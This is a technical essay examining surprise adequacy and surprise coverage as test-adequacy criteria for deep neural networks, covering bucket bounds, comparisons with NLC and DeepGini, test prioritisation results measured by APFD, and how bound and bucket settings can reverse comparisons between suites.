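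The discarding rule has another drawback, which Kim and colleagues mention only briefly. It favors outputs far from the mean, which aren't always new. If a suite has produced outputs of +10 and −10, a test that produces 0 lowers the variance from 100 to 66.7, so NLC discards it, even though the network may never have produced an output near 0 before.

The reply's remaining objection is that NLC has no known maximum. Kim and colleagues follow a textbook definition by Ammann and Offutt, in which a coverage criterion is a rule that imposes specific requirements on a set of tests. A tester can then count how many requirements the suite has met. NLC imposes none, so a tester can't convert a score of 400 to a percentage or tell from it how much work remains. Yuan and colleagues suggest watching for a plateau, but this only partly answers the objection, because a score may also stop rising when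 new inputs become repetitive.

NLC is also less free of settings than it seems, because one layer largely determines the score and the tester doesn't choose which. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total NLC for every network and dataset, because its outputs vary on a much larger scale.

### What the buckets give surprise coverage

Kim and colleagues don't count a surprise score without buckets as a coverage criterion because, like NLC, it is continuous and has no maximum. Bounds and buckets turn the scale into a finite list of requirements, such as having at least one input that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. As a result, surprise coverage never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on their order, and has a maximum of 100%.

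This argument shows that surprise coverage has the form of a coverage criterion, but not that its buckets are worth filling. A tester could divide the range of average image brightness into 1,000 intervals and report the share that a suite fills. That measure would never fall as the suite grew, would not depend on the order of the inputs and would have a maximum of 100%, all without involving the network. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, reports a similar complaint about Weyuker's axioms. Several researchers doubted that the axioms could help anyone choose between criteria, because most criteria satisfied them equally well.

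The known maximum is also less useful for surprise coverage than it sounds. Weyuker's first axiom, which she considered the most important, is that every program must have a finite, adequate set of tests. Branch coverage fails this axiom because some programs contain branches that no input can reach. A tester who has covered 80% of the branches may not know whether to keep looking for inputs that reach the other 20%.

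Some surprise coverage buckets may have no realistic input to fill them, so a tester may be unable to reach full coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that full coverage is rarely practical for ordinary software either, and that developers settle for a reasonable level. But a developer can look at an untested branch and decide whether it matters, while an empty bucket gives the tester much less information for that decision. So although surprise coverage has a clear maximum, testers have no clear way to decide what lower level is enough.

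A stopping rule can use something other than coverage. *AdaStop* (2026) proposes deciding when to stop based on how many faults testing is still uncovering and the cost of continuing. It lists NLC among the test selection methods that work to a fixed budget and have no principled stopping rule.

Two of the reply's five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also created surprise coverage, and the acknowledgments thank the third creator, Robert Feldt, for his feedback. This overlap matters for the reply's favourable treatment of surprise coverage, but not for its case against NLC, since anyone can check the variance example by hand. The reply explains how buckets solve NLC's problems, but it doesn't address whether surprise coverage's buckets give a tester useful information.

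### What would satisfy both sides

Kim and colleagues accept that a continuous criterion may be possible. It would have to depend only on which tests are in the suite, never fall when tests are added, and have a maximum that a real suite could approach. To satisfy Yuan and colleagues as well, it would have to use neuron outputs without dividing them into intervals, and reflect both how neurons vary together and where their outputs are dense. They would also require it to run quickly and need no tuning.

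The general theory of test adequacy does not rule out a coverage measure without buckets. Zhu and colleagues define adequacy as any number from 0 to 1 that depends on the program, its specification and the set of tests, with no mention of separate targets. In the axioms they describe, an empty set scores 0, exhaustive testing scores 1, extra tests never lower the score, and a given test adds less as the suite grows. They also describe a technical condition on the limit that an ever-growing suite approaches.

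Fixed buckets are easy to remove when measuring coverage of surprise scores. Each input could cover a short stretch of the scale centred on its own score, and coverage would be the share of the scale that the stretches cover together. In the six-input example from the first section, with an upper bound of 2 and stretches 0.2 wide, coverage would be 41.5% instead of 40%. The input at 0.38 would add 1.5 percentage points, whereas with buckets it added nothing. This measure never falls as inputs are added, doesn't depend on their order and can reach 100%.

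It still has two settings, the upper bound and the width of the stretches. A fixed rule could set the upper bound from the training data. Yuan and colleagues seem to accept that solution, since they count NBC and SNAC as free of settings although both take their limits from the training data. Both measures also have a maximum of 100%, so a measure can have a known maximum without anything to tune. The width is harder to derive because it requires a rule for how much of the scale a single test covers.

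Extending the idea from one score to the full activation trace is much harder. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the volume a suite covers, but warn that this could be hard to compute and wouldn't translate naturally into a percentage. For example, if each test covered a tenth of the range of every neuron in a layer of 128, covering the whole space would take at least 10¹²⁸ tests.

Kim and colleagues also propose a stand-in for volume that takes less computation, the determinant of the covariance matrix, which shrinks when neurons move together. If two neurons each have a variance of 4 and vary independently, NLC is 2 and the determinant is 16. If they move in lockstep, their outputs all fall on a line, yet NLC doubles to 4 while the determinant drops to 0. The determinant better describes how much space the outputs fill, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same basic faults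 as NLC, because it can fall when the suite grows and has no maximum.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on choosing benchmarks for language models, gives a variance-based measure that avoids both faults. It scores a set of benchmarks by the share of total variance that lies in the directions the set spans. Adding a benchmark never lowers the score, and the full list scores 1. This maximum exists because the list is finite, but there is no such list of the possible inputs to an image classifier. The measure would also reach its maximum too easily on activation traces, since 128 sufficiently different inputs would span every direction in a layer of 128 neurons.

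Surprise coverage reduces each trace to a single distance, which leaves few enough buckets for a real suite to fill. But the distance omits the direction in which the trace departs from the training data. Replacing the buckets with a continuous scale would not restore the direction, so Yuan and colleagues' objection about how neurons vary together would still apply.

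## The case for ranking single inputs instead of scoring suites

Some researchers keep the surprise score but drop the coverage figure built from it. If the score shows which inputs a network is likely to get wrong, testers can label and run those inputs first, which is called test prioritisation. This helps most when inputs are easy to collect but laborious to label. For example, a fleet of cars can record millions of road images, but a person has to check what each one shows. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes surprise adequacy as unusual among the criteria of its time because it could assess each input individually.

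### Evidence that the scores predict errors

In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues sorted the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise. They measured each network's accuracy on a set that started with the least surprising images and grew to include more surprising ones. For comparison, they also built sets starting with the most surprising images and sets that grew at random. Accuracy fell as they added more surprising images. Because the images were unaltered, this is the paper's most direct evidence that surprise predicts ordinary errors, although the paper reports the results as curves without a summary number.

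The paper gives more precise figures for adversarial examples. For each attack, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the DSA scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 of each. They graded it by ROC-AUC, the scale introduced earlier on which 50% is guessing. With DSA computed from all neurons, the results were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
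| FGSM | 98.34% | 76.81% |
| BIM-A | 99.38% | 72.93% |
| BIM-B | 96.97% | 71.66% |
| JSMA | 97.10% | 88.96% |
| C&W | 99.04% | 92.84% |

A figure of 71.66% means that the classifier scores a randomly chosen BIM-B image as more adversarial than a randomly chosen ordinary image about 72% of the time. Using only the deepest layer raised that figure to 90.47% but lowered the FGSM figure from 76.81% to 70.35%. A tester who doesn't know the attack in advance therefore can't be sure which layer to choose.

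Detecting altered images is also easier than predicting errors. This experiment counts an unaltered image that the network misclassifies as ordinary, even though a tester would want to find it.

### Sorting by score and filling buckets

The simplest way to prioritise tests by surprise is to sort them from the highest score to the lowest. The coverage-additional method (CAM), which testers also use with code coverage, instead repeatedly picks the input that adds the most coverage beyond what the inputs already picked have covered. CAM can work well for ordinary programs, because one test may reach hundreds of new statements and another only two.

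With surprise coverage, each input adds one bucket or none, so CAM can barely distinguish between inputs. The table shows both methods applied to the six-input example from the first section, with ten buckets and an upper bound of 2. CAM breaks ties by taking the input with the lowest score first.

| Pick | Sorting by score | CAM | Inputs tied for the CAM pick | Coverage under CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
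| 1 | 2.40 | 0.15 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.15 | 2.40 | 1 | 40% |

Five of the six inputs tie at the start because each would fill one empty bucket. CAM gives the input at 1.10 no priority over the one at 0.15. It only favors inputs that would fill an empty bucket, and after four picks none are left. The remaining two inputs add no coverage, and CAM ranks last the input that sorting by score would rank first.

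On a real test set, CAM would also stop ranking inputs early. The 10,000 MNIST images in the 2018 coverage experiment filled 460 buckets under DSA, so CAM would have run out of new buckets after 460 picks and left the other 9,540 images tied. A tester could empty the buckets and make another pass, which would keep spreading the picks across the range. But CAM still wouldn't favour a surprising input over a familiar one when both would fill an empty bucket.

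Researchers usually grade an ordering by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), counting each misclassified input as one fault. If N inputs include M errors at positions p₁ to p_M in the order, then:

APFD = 1 − (p₁ + … + p_M) / (N · M) + 1 / (2N)

A random order has an APFD of about 50%. Suppose the network gets the inputs that score 1.10 and 2.40 wrong. Sorting by score puts them first and second, for an APFD of 83%. The CAM order in the table puts them fourth and sixth, for 25%. With the best possible tie-breaking, CAM would put them first and fifth, for 58%.

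### The 2022 replication

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared sorting by score with CAM on a large scale. It replicated an earlier study by Feng and colleagues, which had proposed a rival method called DeepGini. DeepGini ignores the network's inner layers and uses only the probabilities the network assigns to each class. It squares these, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1. A network that gives two classes 90% and 10% scores 0.18, and one that is split evenly scores 0.5, so inputs with uncertain predictions come first.

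The replication covered 39 ways of ordering tests and repeated each experiment with 100 separately trained networks. It used three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and IMDb, a set of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a harder one that added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

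Feng and colleagues had used adversarial examples for the harder set. Weiss and Tonella thought this favoured DeepGini, because many attacks change an image only until a wrong class scores slightly higher than the rest. The network's output then shows high uncertainty, which is what DeepGini measures.

For surprise coverage, the researchers kept the usual 1,000 buckets but set the upper bound from the scores observed on the test set. Each input then filled exactly one bucket, so another common method, ranking inputs by how much each covers alone, would have tied them all. They therefore used CAM for coverage and sorted the raw scores from highest to lowest. The table gives the APFD of the raw scores, in per cent, first on the ordinary test set and then on the harder one. LSA and MDSA are the per-class versions.

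| Ordering | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| MDSA | 89.9 / 68.6 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 56.1 / 53.0 | 65.8 / 64.1 |
| LSA | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

On the ordinary MNIST images, CAM with DSA buckets reached roughly 65%, while sorting the same scores directly reached 92.5%. Weiss and Tonella left the coverage orderings out of their printed table for lack of space. In one passage they call these orderings "just mildly inferior" to the raw scores, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 27 points. In their summary, they say raw scores "often" do better.

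Suppose CAM fills k buckets, those k picks contain a share s of all the errors, spread evenly among them, and the remaining inputs run in random order. The APFD is then roughly 50% plus half the difference between s and k/N, where N is the total number of inputs. If k were 460 out of 10,000, as in the 2018 experiment, an APFD of 65% would mean that about 35% of the errors came in the first 4.6% of the order. So the buckets help somewhat on MNIST, probably because highly surprising images are rare and often have a bucket to themselves. Sorting by score uses the same information without stopping after the first image in each bucket.

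The results also limit the case for ranking by surprise. LSA was no better than random ordering on CIFAR-10, so the argument depends heavily on DSA. DeepGini beat every surprise score in the table on all eight test sets. It also took about one second on MNIST, while DSA took almost 18 minutes. Ranking inputs by the network's confidence in its chosen class worked about as well as DeepGini. When used to choose inputs for retraining, however, DSA did not differ significantly from the methods based on output probabilities.

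Weiss and Tonella released their code as the dnn-tip library. They document how to convert surprise scores into coverage profiles but advise against doing so, "based on our empirical results". Those results concern prioritisation and retraining, and they caution in their paper that the results might not carry over to other tasks.

### Results from 2026

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared a new prioritisation method, DuFP, with surprise coverage on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in ordinary, corrupted and adversarial versions. Following Weiss and Tonella, they converted six kinds of surprise score into coverage and ordered the inputs by CAM.

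The resulting APFDs ranged from 49.3% to 61.4%, and those for DSA stayed between 49.3% and 50.5%. On the ordinary test sets, DeepGini scored between 77.2% and 90.7%. It did much worse on the adversarial versions of the three datasets of small images, scoring between 49.6% and 51.6%, slightly below one of the surprise coverage orderings. Attacks therefore don't always produce the kind of uncertainty that DeepGini can detect.

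Ties alone limit how well CAM can do here. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 1,970 of the 10,000 ordinary test images. With 1,000 buckets, CAM can guide at most the first 1,000 picks, leaving the rest tied. Even if all of those picks were errors and the remaining inputs ran in random order, the APFD would be only about 70%, compared with 90% for a perfect ordering and the 77% that DeepGini scored.

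Li and colleagues describe surprise-based methods as correlating little with fault detection, but their experiment tested surprise scores only after converting them to buckets, so it doesn't show this for the scores themselves. Their own method, DuFP, includes something very close to a surprise score. It combines an "ambiguity" score, which compares the predicted class with its strongest competitor, and an "atypicality" score, which is 1 divided by the estimated density of training data around the input within the predicted class. DuFP takes logarithms before combining the two, which turns atypicality into −log f(x), the same formula as per-class LSA except that the density is estimated differently.

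The ranking depended mostly on ambiguity, and the default weight on atypicality was only 0.2. But combining the two scores typically worked better than using either alone, and DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 tests. A density-based surprise score can therefore improve a ranking even when it is a weak guide by itself.

Two other studies from 2026 used the scores to rank inputs without buckets. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared orderings on 14 combinations of dataset and network, using a scale on which a perfect order scores 1. DSA scored between 0.728 and 0.982, while random order scored between 0.507 and 0.650. DSA beat DeepGini in six of the 14 cases and never trailed it by more than 0.03. Over just the first 500 inputs, however, DSA scored lower than DeepGini in all 14.

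In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for DSA. They used each of 15 methods to pick between 50 and 200 inputs in 22 classification settings covering digits, film reviews and Android apps. With an average of 125 inputs picked, DSA found 105 errors and DeepGini found 59. DSA was in the statistically best group in 21 of the 22 settings, while LSA often did no better than random selection.

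The size of the test budget can't fully explain the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues also looked at the top of the ranking and both studies included MNIST and IMDb. Differences in networks, layers or implementation may explain it. Both studies found DSA a better guide than LSA in most cases, and *MetaSel* (2025), which proposes another selection method, reports the same advantage for DSA over the other surprise scores. None of these results depends on dividing the scores into buckets.

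### Finding errors early and judging a suite

A defender of surprise coverage can reply that these experiments test it on the wrong task. An adequacy criterion is meant to help a tester decide whether a suite is thorough enough, whereas a ranking only orders the inputs the tester already has. For example, a ranking can order a pool of daytime road images very well without showing that night-time images are missing. Surprise coverage might reveal that gap if night-time images would land in empty buckets, but it would miss it if daytime images had already filled those buckets.

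Surprise coverage was also never meant to put errors first, which is what APFD rewards. It is designed to give as much credit for a familiar input as for a strange one. A low APFD is therefore a good reason not to use CAM for finding errors quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether a suite with high coverage is thorough.

Inputs ranked to find errors can be a poor basis for estimating accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an estimate of a classifier's accuracy from the inputs that DSA ranked highest would have been wrong by 73 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for a random sample. The errors that DSA found were also sometimes repetitive. When the researchers grouped similar errors, DSA had the most groups on average, at about 10. But for one film-review network, its 116 errors fell into only two groups, while a method that mixed uncertain and randomly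 chosen inputs found 37 errors in between seven and eight groups.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) also treats early error-finding and accuracy estimation as separate goals. It covers 17 language models trained for tasks such as finding security flaws in code. Measures of the model's uncertainty worked well for finding errors early, while measures based on its internal representations, which include surprise scores, were more reliable for estimating accuracy. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because Asgari and colleagues also used the scores to guide statistical sampling, not just to pick the top-ranked inputs.

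Surprise coverage doesn't automatically solve the estimation problem either. A sample of one input per filled bucket would give a rare, bizarre image the same weight as an image from a bucket that holds hundreds. The tester would have to weight each result by the number of inputs in its bucket, which the coverage figure doesn't record. Li and colleagues acknowledge that selection has a related problem, because running only the top-ranked inputs may leave testing incomplete. They prefer to rank the whole pool so that the low-ranked inputs remain available.

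The reply is also awkward for Kim and colleagues, who created surprise coverage, because they wrote in 2018 that an adequacy criterion has to guide the choice of individual inputs to be useful in practice. Sorting by score meets that standard better than filling buckets does. That leaves the coverage figure with the task of judging whole suites, and none of the prioritisation experiments tested how well it does this.

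A tester could still use a ranking to decide when to stop, by working down the list until new errors became rare. The stopping rule in *AdaStop* similarly depends on how many faults testing is still uncovering. Rare new errors would suggest that few remain in the pool, but they wouldn't rule out errors on inputs the pool lacks, such as night-time images.

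## How the upper bound and bucket count change the result

A tester who compares suites by surprise coverage has to choose an upper bound and a number of buckets, and both choices can affect which suite scores higher. Researchers have mostly copied the number of buckets from the original paper, but they have set the upper bound in several ways.

### Settings in published studies

Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets throughout the 2018 paper, so the width of each bucket depended only on the upper bound, which they chose by hand.

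| Network and score | Upper bound | Width of each bucket |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSA | 2,000 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, LSA | 100 | 0.1 |
| Dave-2, LSA | 150 | 0.15 |
| Chauffeur, LSA | 5 | 0.005 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, DSA | 2 | 0.002 |

The LSA buckets for MNIST were 400 times as wide as those for Chauffeur. LSA is based on the logarithm of a density, so a difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio between two densities. Two digits in the same MNIST bucket could differ in estimated density by a factor of up to 7.4, while two road images in the same Chauffeur bucket could differ by only about 0.5%. The original test images scored 29.5% on LSC for MNIST and 48.9% for Chauffeur, but the bucket widths differ too much for these figures to show which network had the more thorough tests.

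LSA needs different bounds partly because it depends on the scale of the neurons' outputs, which can change without affecting the network's predictions. For example, doubling every output in a layer of 128 neurons and halving the next layer's weights on those outputs leaves the predictions the same, but the traces spread over a volume 2¹²⁸ times as large. If the humps in the density estimate widen along with the traces, as they do under the rule Kim and colleagues used, every LSA score rises by 128 × ln 2, or about 89. With the CIFAR-10 bound of 100, inputs that used to score between about 11 and 100 would no longer count toward coverage. DSA and MDSA scores would not change, because both measure distance relative to how far apart the training traces lie.

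One DSA bound may not suit every classifier. Kim and colleagues used 2 for both of theirs, but DSA scores can go far higher on other networks. When Yuan and colleagues used DSA buckets 1 unit wide on ResNet50, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images filled 34 buckets that the training data had left empty, so at least one image must have scored 33 or more.

Users can also easily apply an unsuitable bound by accident, because the example DSA command in the code that Kim and colleagues released keeps the default bound, which suits LSA. Each bucket is then 2 units wide, so under the published formula, every DSA score in the paper's range of 0 to 2 would fall into the first bucket. A suite with all its scores in that range would have a coverage of 0.1%, however varied the scores were.

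Later studies kept the 1,000 buckets for consistency with earlier work. These include *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) and a study by Weiss and Tonella. All three set the upper bound from observed scores rather than by hand, but they did not all use the same scores.

Recent software doesn't always make these settings prominent. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs LSA, DSA and several other adequacy measures through a common interface. The paper's table of representative settings lists the layer for both scores and a variance threshold for LSA, but no upper bound or number of buckets. The tool uses default values if the user doesn't supply a configuration file.

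### How a new bound can reverse a comparison

Suppose a tester compares two suites of four inputs each. Suite A has DSA scores of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.55. Suite B has scores of 0.05, 1.15, 1.35 and 1.55. The first two rows below keep ten buckets and change only the upper bound. The other two rows also change the number of buckets, to separate the effect of the bound from that of bucket width.

| Upper bound | Buckets | Bucket width | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
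|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 60% | 20% |

Suite B scores higher with a bound of 2 because A's inputs at 0.45 and 0.55 share a bucket. Lowering the bound to 1 puts suite A far ahead, because three of B's inputs no longer count and the narrower buckets separate those two inputs in A.

Most of the reversal comes from lowering the upper bound, which excludes inputs whose surprise is above the new bound. Lowering it from 2 to 1 while keeping the bucket width at 0.2 gives A a lead of 40 percentage points. Halving the width while keeping the bound at 2 makes the suites tie.

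Which bound is better depends on what B's three surprising inputs are. If they are blurred digits that the network will encounter in use, B is the more useful suite, and a bound of 1 hides its main advantage. If they are pictures of traffic signs, a bound of 2 raises B's score for irrelevant tests. The tester can't determine which is the case from the scores alone.

With a single bucket, any suite that has at least one score in range gets 100%. With a very large number of buckets, nearly every input in range has its own bucket, so the number filled is close to the number of those inputs. A useful bucket count must be somewhere in between, but the definition doesn't specify it.

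### Excluding the top tenth of scores

Chen and colleagues tested the upper bound as part of a larger study of whether coverage tracks a test suite's ability to reveal errors. They found no published guidance on setting the bound, so they asked the creators of surprise coverage. Following the creators' advice, they set the upper bound to the highest score among all the test inputs for a network and the lower bound to the lowest.

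For each network and attack method, they built 500 suites of 1,000 images, mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. This statistic compares two rankings, and is 1 if suites with more adversarial inputs always have higher coverage and −1 if they always have lower coverage.

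For four networks, they repeated the calculation with a lower bound on what counts as too surprising, set so that the top tenth of the scores lay above it. The results for the FGSM attack were:

| Dataset and network | LSC, bound at highest score | LSC, top tenth excluded | DSC, bound at highest score | DSC, top tenth excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
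| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.31 | −0.73 | 0.26 | −0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.71 | −0.86 | −0.21 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.69 | −0.76 |

On ResNet-20, the suites with the most adversarial inputs tended to have the highest LSC under one bound and the lowest under the other. The other three attacks gave similar results. Of the 32 correlations in the experiment, 28 fell when the bound changed. The four exceptions were all for LSC on CIFAR-100, where the correlations started negative and moved closer to zero.

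The likely explanation is that many of the most surprising inputs were adversarial and no longer counted toward coverage. The pool held equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs. If the top tenth of scores all came from adversarial inputs, the new bound would exclude a fifth of the adversarial inputs and none of the natural ones. A suite with 900 adversarial inputs would then lose about 180 of them, while a suite with 100 would lose about 20.

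Narrower buckets could widen the gap. If the highest score were 2,000 and the top tenth began at 400, the new bound would narrow each bucket from 2 to 0.4. Natural inputs that had shared a bucket might then fall into separate ones, while the remaining adversarial inputs would spread out less if their scores were almost identical. Chen and colleagues found that many adversarial inputs on VGG-16 scored higher than natural ones but fell into very few buckets. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it.

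Chen and colleagues describe the change in the bound as relatively slight. That fits the number of inputs excluded, but the range of scores may have shrunk much more, because a few extreme scores can account for most of that range.

The new bound was also a poor approximation of what a careful tester would choose. Kim and colleagues wanted the bound to exclude irrelevant inputs, but adversarial examples usually look almost the same as the images they came from. A bound that excludes the top tenth of inputs does so even if every input is relevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable way to find the right value. The experiment shows that two bounds a tester could plausibly choose can lead to opposite conclusions, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen bound would give bad results.

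### Replacing two settings with one width

Yuan and colleagues found it hard to tune the upper bound and the number of buckets separately, so they replaced both with the bucket width, T = U/n. The buckets continue upwards without a limit, and the result is the number of buckets filled, not a percentage. To recover a percentage, the tester chooses an upper bound U, ignores any filled buckets above it and calculates:

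SC = T · (number of filled buckets up to U) / U

With T at 0.2, suite B from the earlier example fills four buckets. If U is 2, its coverage is 0.2 × 4 / 2, or 40%. If U is 1, only the first of the four buckets remains, and coverage is 0.2 × 1 / 1, or 20%.

This approach lets the tester change the bucket width without changing which inputs count. In the original formula, lowering the upper bound with a fixed number of buckets changes both.

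The count of filled buckets and the original percentage can rank suites differently if some scores lie above the upper bound, although Yuan and colleagues call the two measures equivalent. With buckets of width 0.2, suite B fills four and suite A fills three. With an upper bound of 1, however, A covers 60% of the buckets and B covers 20%. Under the count, any extreme input can fill a bucket, including the irrelevant inputs that the bound was meant to exclude.

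The count also has no maximum, so a suite that fills 423 buckets may have covered most of the range that matters or very little of it. Kim and colleagues raised the same objection to NLC.

Bucket width can reverse a comparison between two test suites even without an upper bound. Yuan and colleagues built two suites for ResNet50, one with 10,000 images and one with 100,000, by adding random noise to 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows how many buckets each suite filled that the training data had not.

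| Measure and bucket width | 10,000 noisy images | 100,000 noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| LSC, 1 | 423 | 628 |
| LSC, 10 | 83 | 69 |
| LSC, 100 | 8 | 7 |
| DSC, 0.01 | 831 | 3,478 |
| DSC, 0.1 | 307 | 426 |
| DSC, 1 | 54 | 39 |
| MDSC, 1 | 675 | 987 |
| MDSC, 10 | 100 | 93 |
| MDSC, 100 | 9 | 10 |

When the buckets were narrowest, the larger suite filled more of them under all three measures, but the smaller suite filled more at some of the greater widths. Repeated runs differed by at most about one bucket, so chance could explain a difference between 8 and 7 buckets but probably not between 83 and 69.

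Narrow buckets favour a suite with many slightly different scores, while wide buckets favour one whose scores cover a longer range. The smaller suite may have had fewer distinct scores but a wider spread. However, narrow buckets don't always favour the larger suite. On MobileNet, another image classifier, the smaller suite led by 574 to 553 on LSC at a width of 1, and the larger one led by 51 to 48 at a width of 10.

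A width that works for one network may be useless for another. Yuan and colleagues used LSC widths of 1, 10 and 100 on CIFAR-10 but 100, 500 and 1,000 on ImageNet. They note that testers have to find the range of distances for each network before using the measure. Their method leaves testers one number to choose instead of two, but they still have to choose it for each network.

### Retraining the same network

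Even a carefully chosen bound may not suit the next version of a network. Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST classifier 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well each network's surprise scores separated ordinary images from altered ones. For adversarial examples, the LSA results ranged from 88.2% to 96.3%, a gap of 8.1 percentage points, while the gap for DSA was 2.3 points. For corrupted images, such as those with changed contrast, the gaps were 3.7 points for LSA and 1.4 for DSA.

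Weiss and colleagues did not measure surprise coverage, and their ROC-AUC figures can't show how much it would have changed, because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining raised every score by 50%, ROC-AUC would stay the same, but many inputs would move to different buckets.

In the two-suite example, with an upper bound of 2 and ten buckets, such a rise would reverse which suite has the higher coverage, even though the tests and the order of their scores would stay the same. Suite A's scores would become 0.075, 0.375, 0.675 and 0.825, and its coverage would rise from 30% to 40%. Two of suite B's inputs would exceed the upper bound, so its coverage would fall from 40% to 20%.

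A team that regularly retrains its network and sees the coverage of a fixed suite fall by ten points can't tell from that figure alone whether the suite has become less suitable or the surprise scores have merely shifted.

Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA over several independently trained networks. They also found that the kernel width in the density estimate affects how much the results vary between training runs, and that two standard rules for setting it kept the variation low. Averaging helps researchers compare methods, but it is less useful to a team releasing one particular network, because the average may not describe that network well.

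### Ways to set the bound

A bound taken from each network's own training scores would adjust to some of these changes. If retraining raised the scores of both the training and test inputs by half, the bound would also rise by half and coverage would stay the same.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues take the lower and upper bounds from the training scores and use the same bounds for every test set. When they score a training input, they leave it out of the comparison set, because otherwise it would be its own nearest neighbour and have a DSA of 0.

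This method assumes that the test data resemble the training data, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues state explicitly. They add that a network that performs poorly because the data have changed needs retraining anyway. The assumption suits their purpose of deciding whether good results on a test set can be trusted. It is less suited to the original aim of including inputs that range from familiar to adversarial, because any input more surprising than every training input fills no bucket.

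A single odd training image can set the upper bound. A tester could avoid this by using a quantile, such as the score that 99% of the training inputs fall below. The bound would then be more stable, but the tester would have to justify choosing 99% over 95% or 99.9%, and the most surprising training inputs would fall above it.

Using the highest surprise score in the test data as the upper bound instead assumes that every test input is relevant. Weiss and Tonella set the bound this way because they assumed that practitioners would do the same. This rule is convenient when the tester has one fixed pool of inputs, but two teams with different pools will get different bounds for the same network.

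The rule causes a more serious problem if the tester resets the bound for each suite. Suite A's highest score is 0.55. With that as the bound and ten buckets, its coverage is 40%. If the tester adds an input that scores 6, the bound rises to 6 and the original four inputs all fall into the first bucket. The new input falls into the last, so coverage drops to 20%. Kim and colleagues criticised NLC for the same fault, that adding a test can lower the score. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using one bound for all the suites they drew from the same pool.

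The overflow bucket in dnn-tip is a compromise that lets the bound stay fixed while giving some credit to inputs above it. It treats all scores above the bound as equivalent. With a bound of 1, suite B's three most surprising inputs would together fill the overflow bucket, so B would fill two buckets and A would fill four. The tester would still have to choose the bound, and B would still lose a comparison that it wins with a bound of 2. An irrelevant picture of a traffic sign could also fill the overflow bucket, just as a difficult but realistic image could.

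## How suite size and extreme inputs drive the score

If two teams use the same upper bound and the same buckets, the team with more tests will usually report higher surprise coverage. Each input fills at most one bucket, so a suite can't fill more buckets than it has inputs. Chen and colleagues, who tested the two upper bounds, built suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs, which could fill at most 10%, 50% and 100% of the 1,000 buckets.

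### Expected coverage for a given number of inputs

Suites seldom reach this ceiling, because inputs share buckets. Suppose m inputs come independently from one source, and each has a chance pᵢ of landing in bucket i. One input misses the bucket with probability 1 − pᵢ, and all m inputs miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. The bucket is therefore filled with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. Averaging over the n buckets gives the expected coverage:

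E[SC] = (1/n) · ([1 − (1 − p₁)ᵐ] + … + [1 − (1 − pₙ)ᵐ])

The table applies the formula to ten buckets. Most inputs from this source have familiar scores, and a few have extreme ones.

| Chance that one input lands in the bucket | Filled by 10 inputs | Filled by 100 inputs | Filled by 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 65.1% | 100% | 100% |
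| 0.05 | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 26.3% | 95.2% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.003 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Expected coverage | 35% | 64% | 92% |

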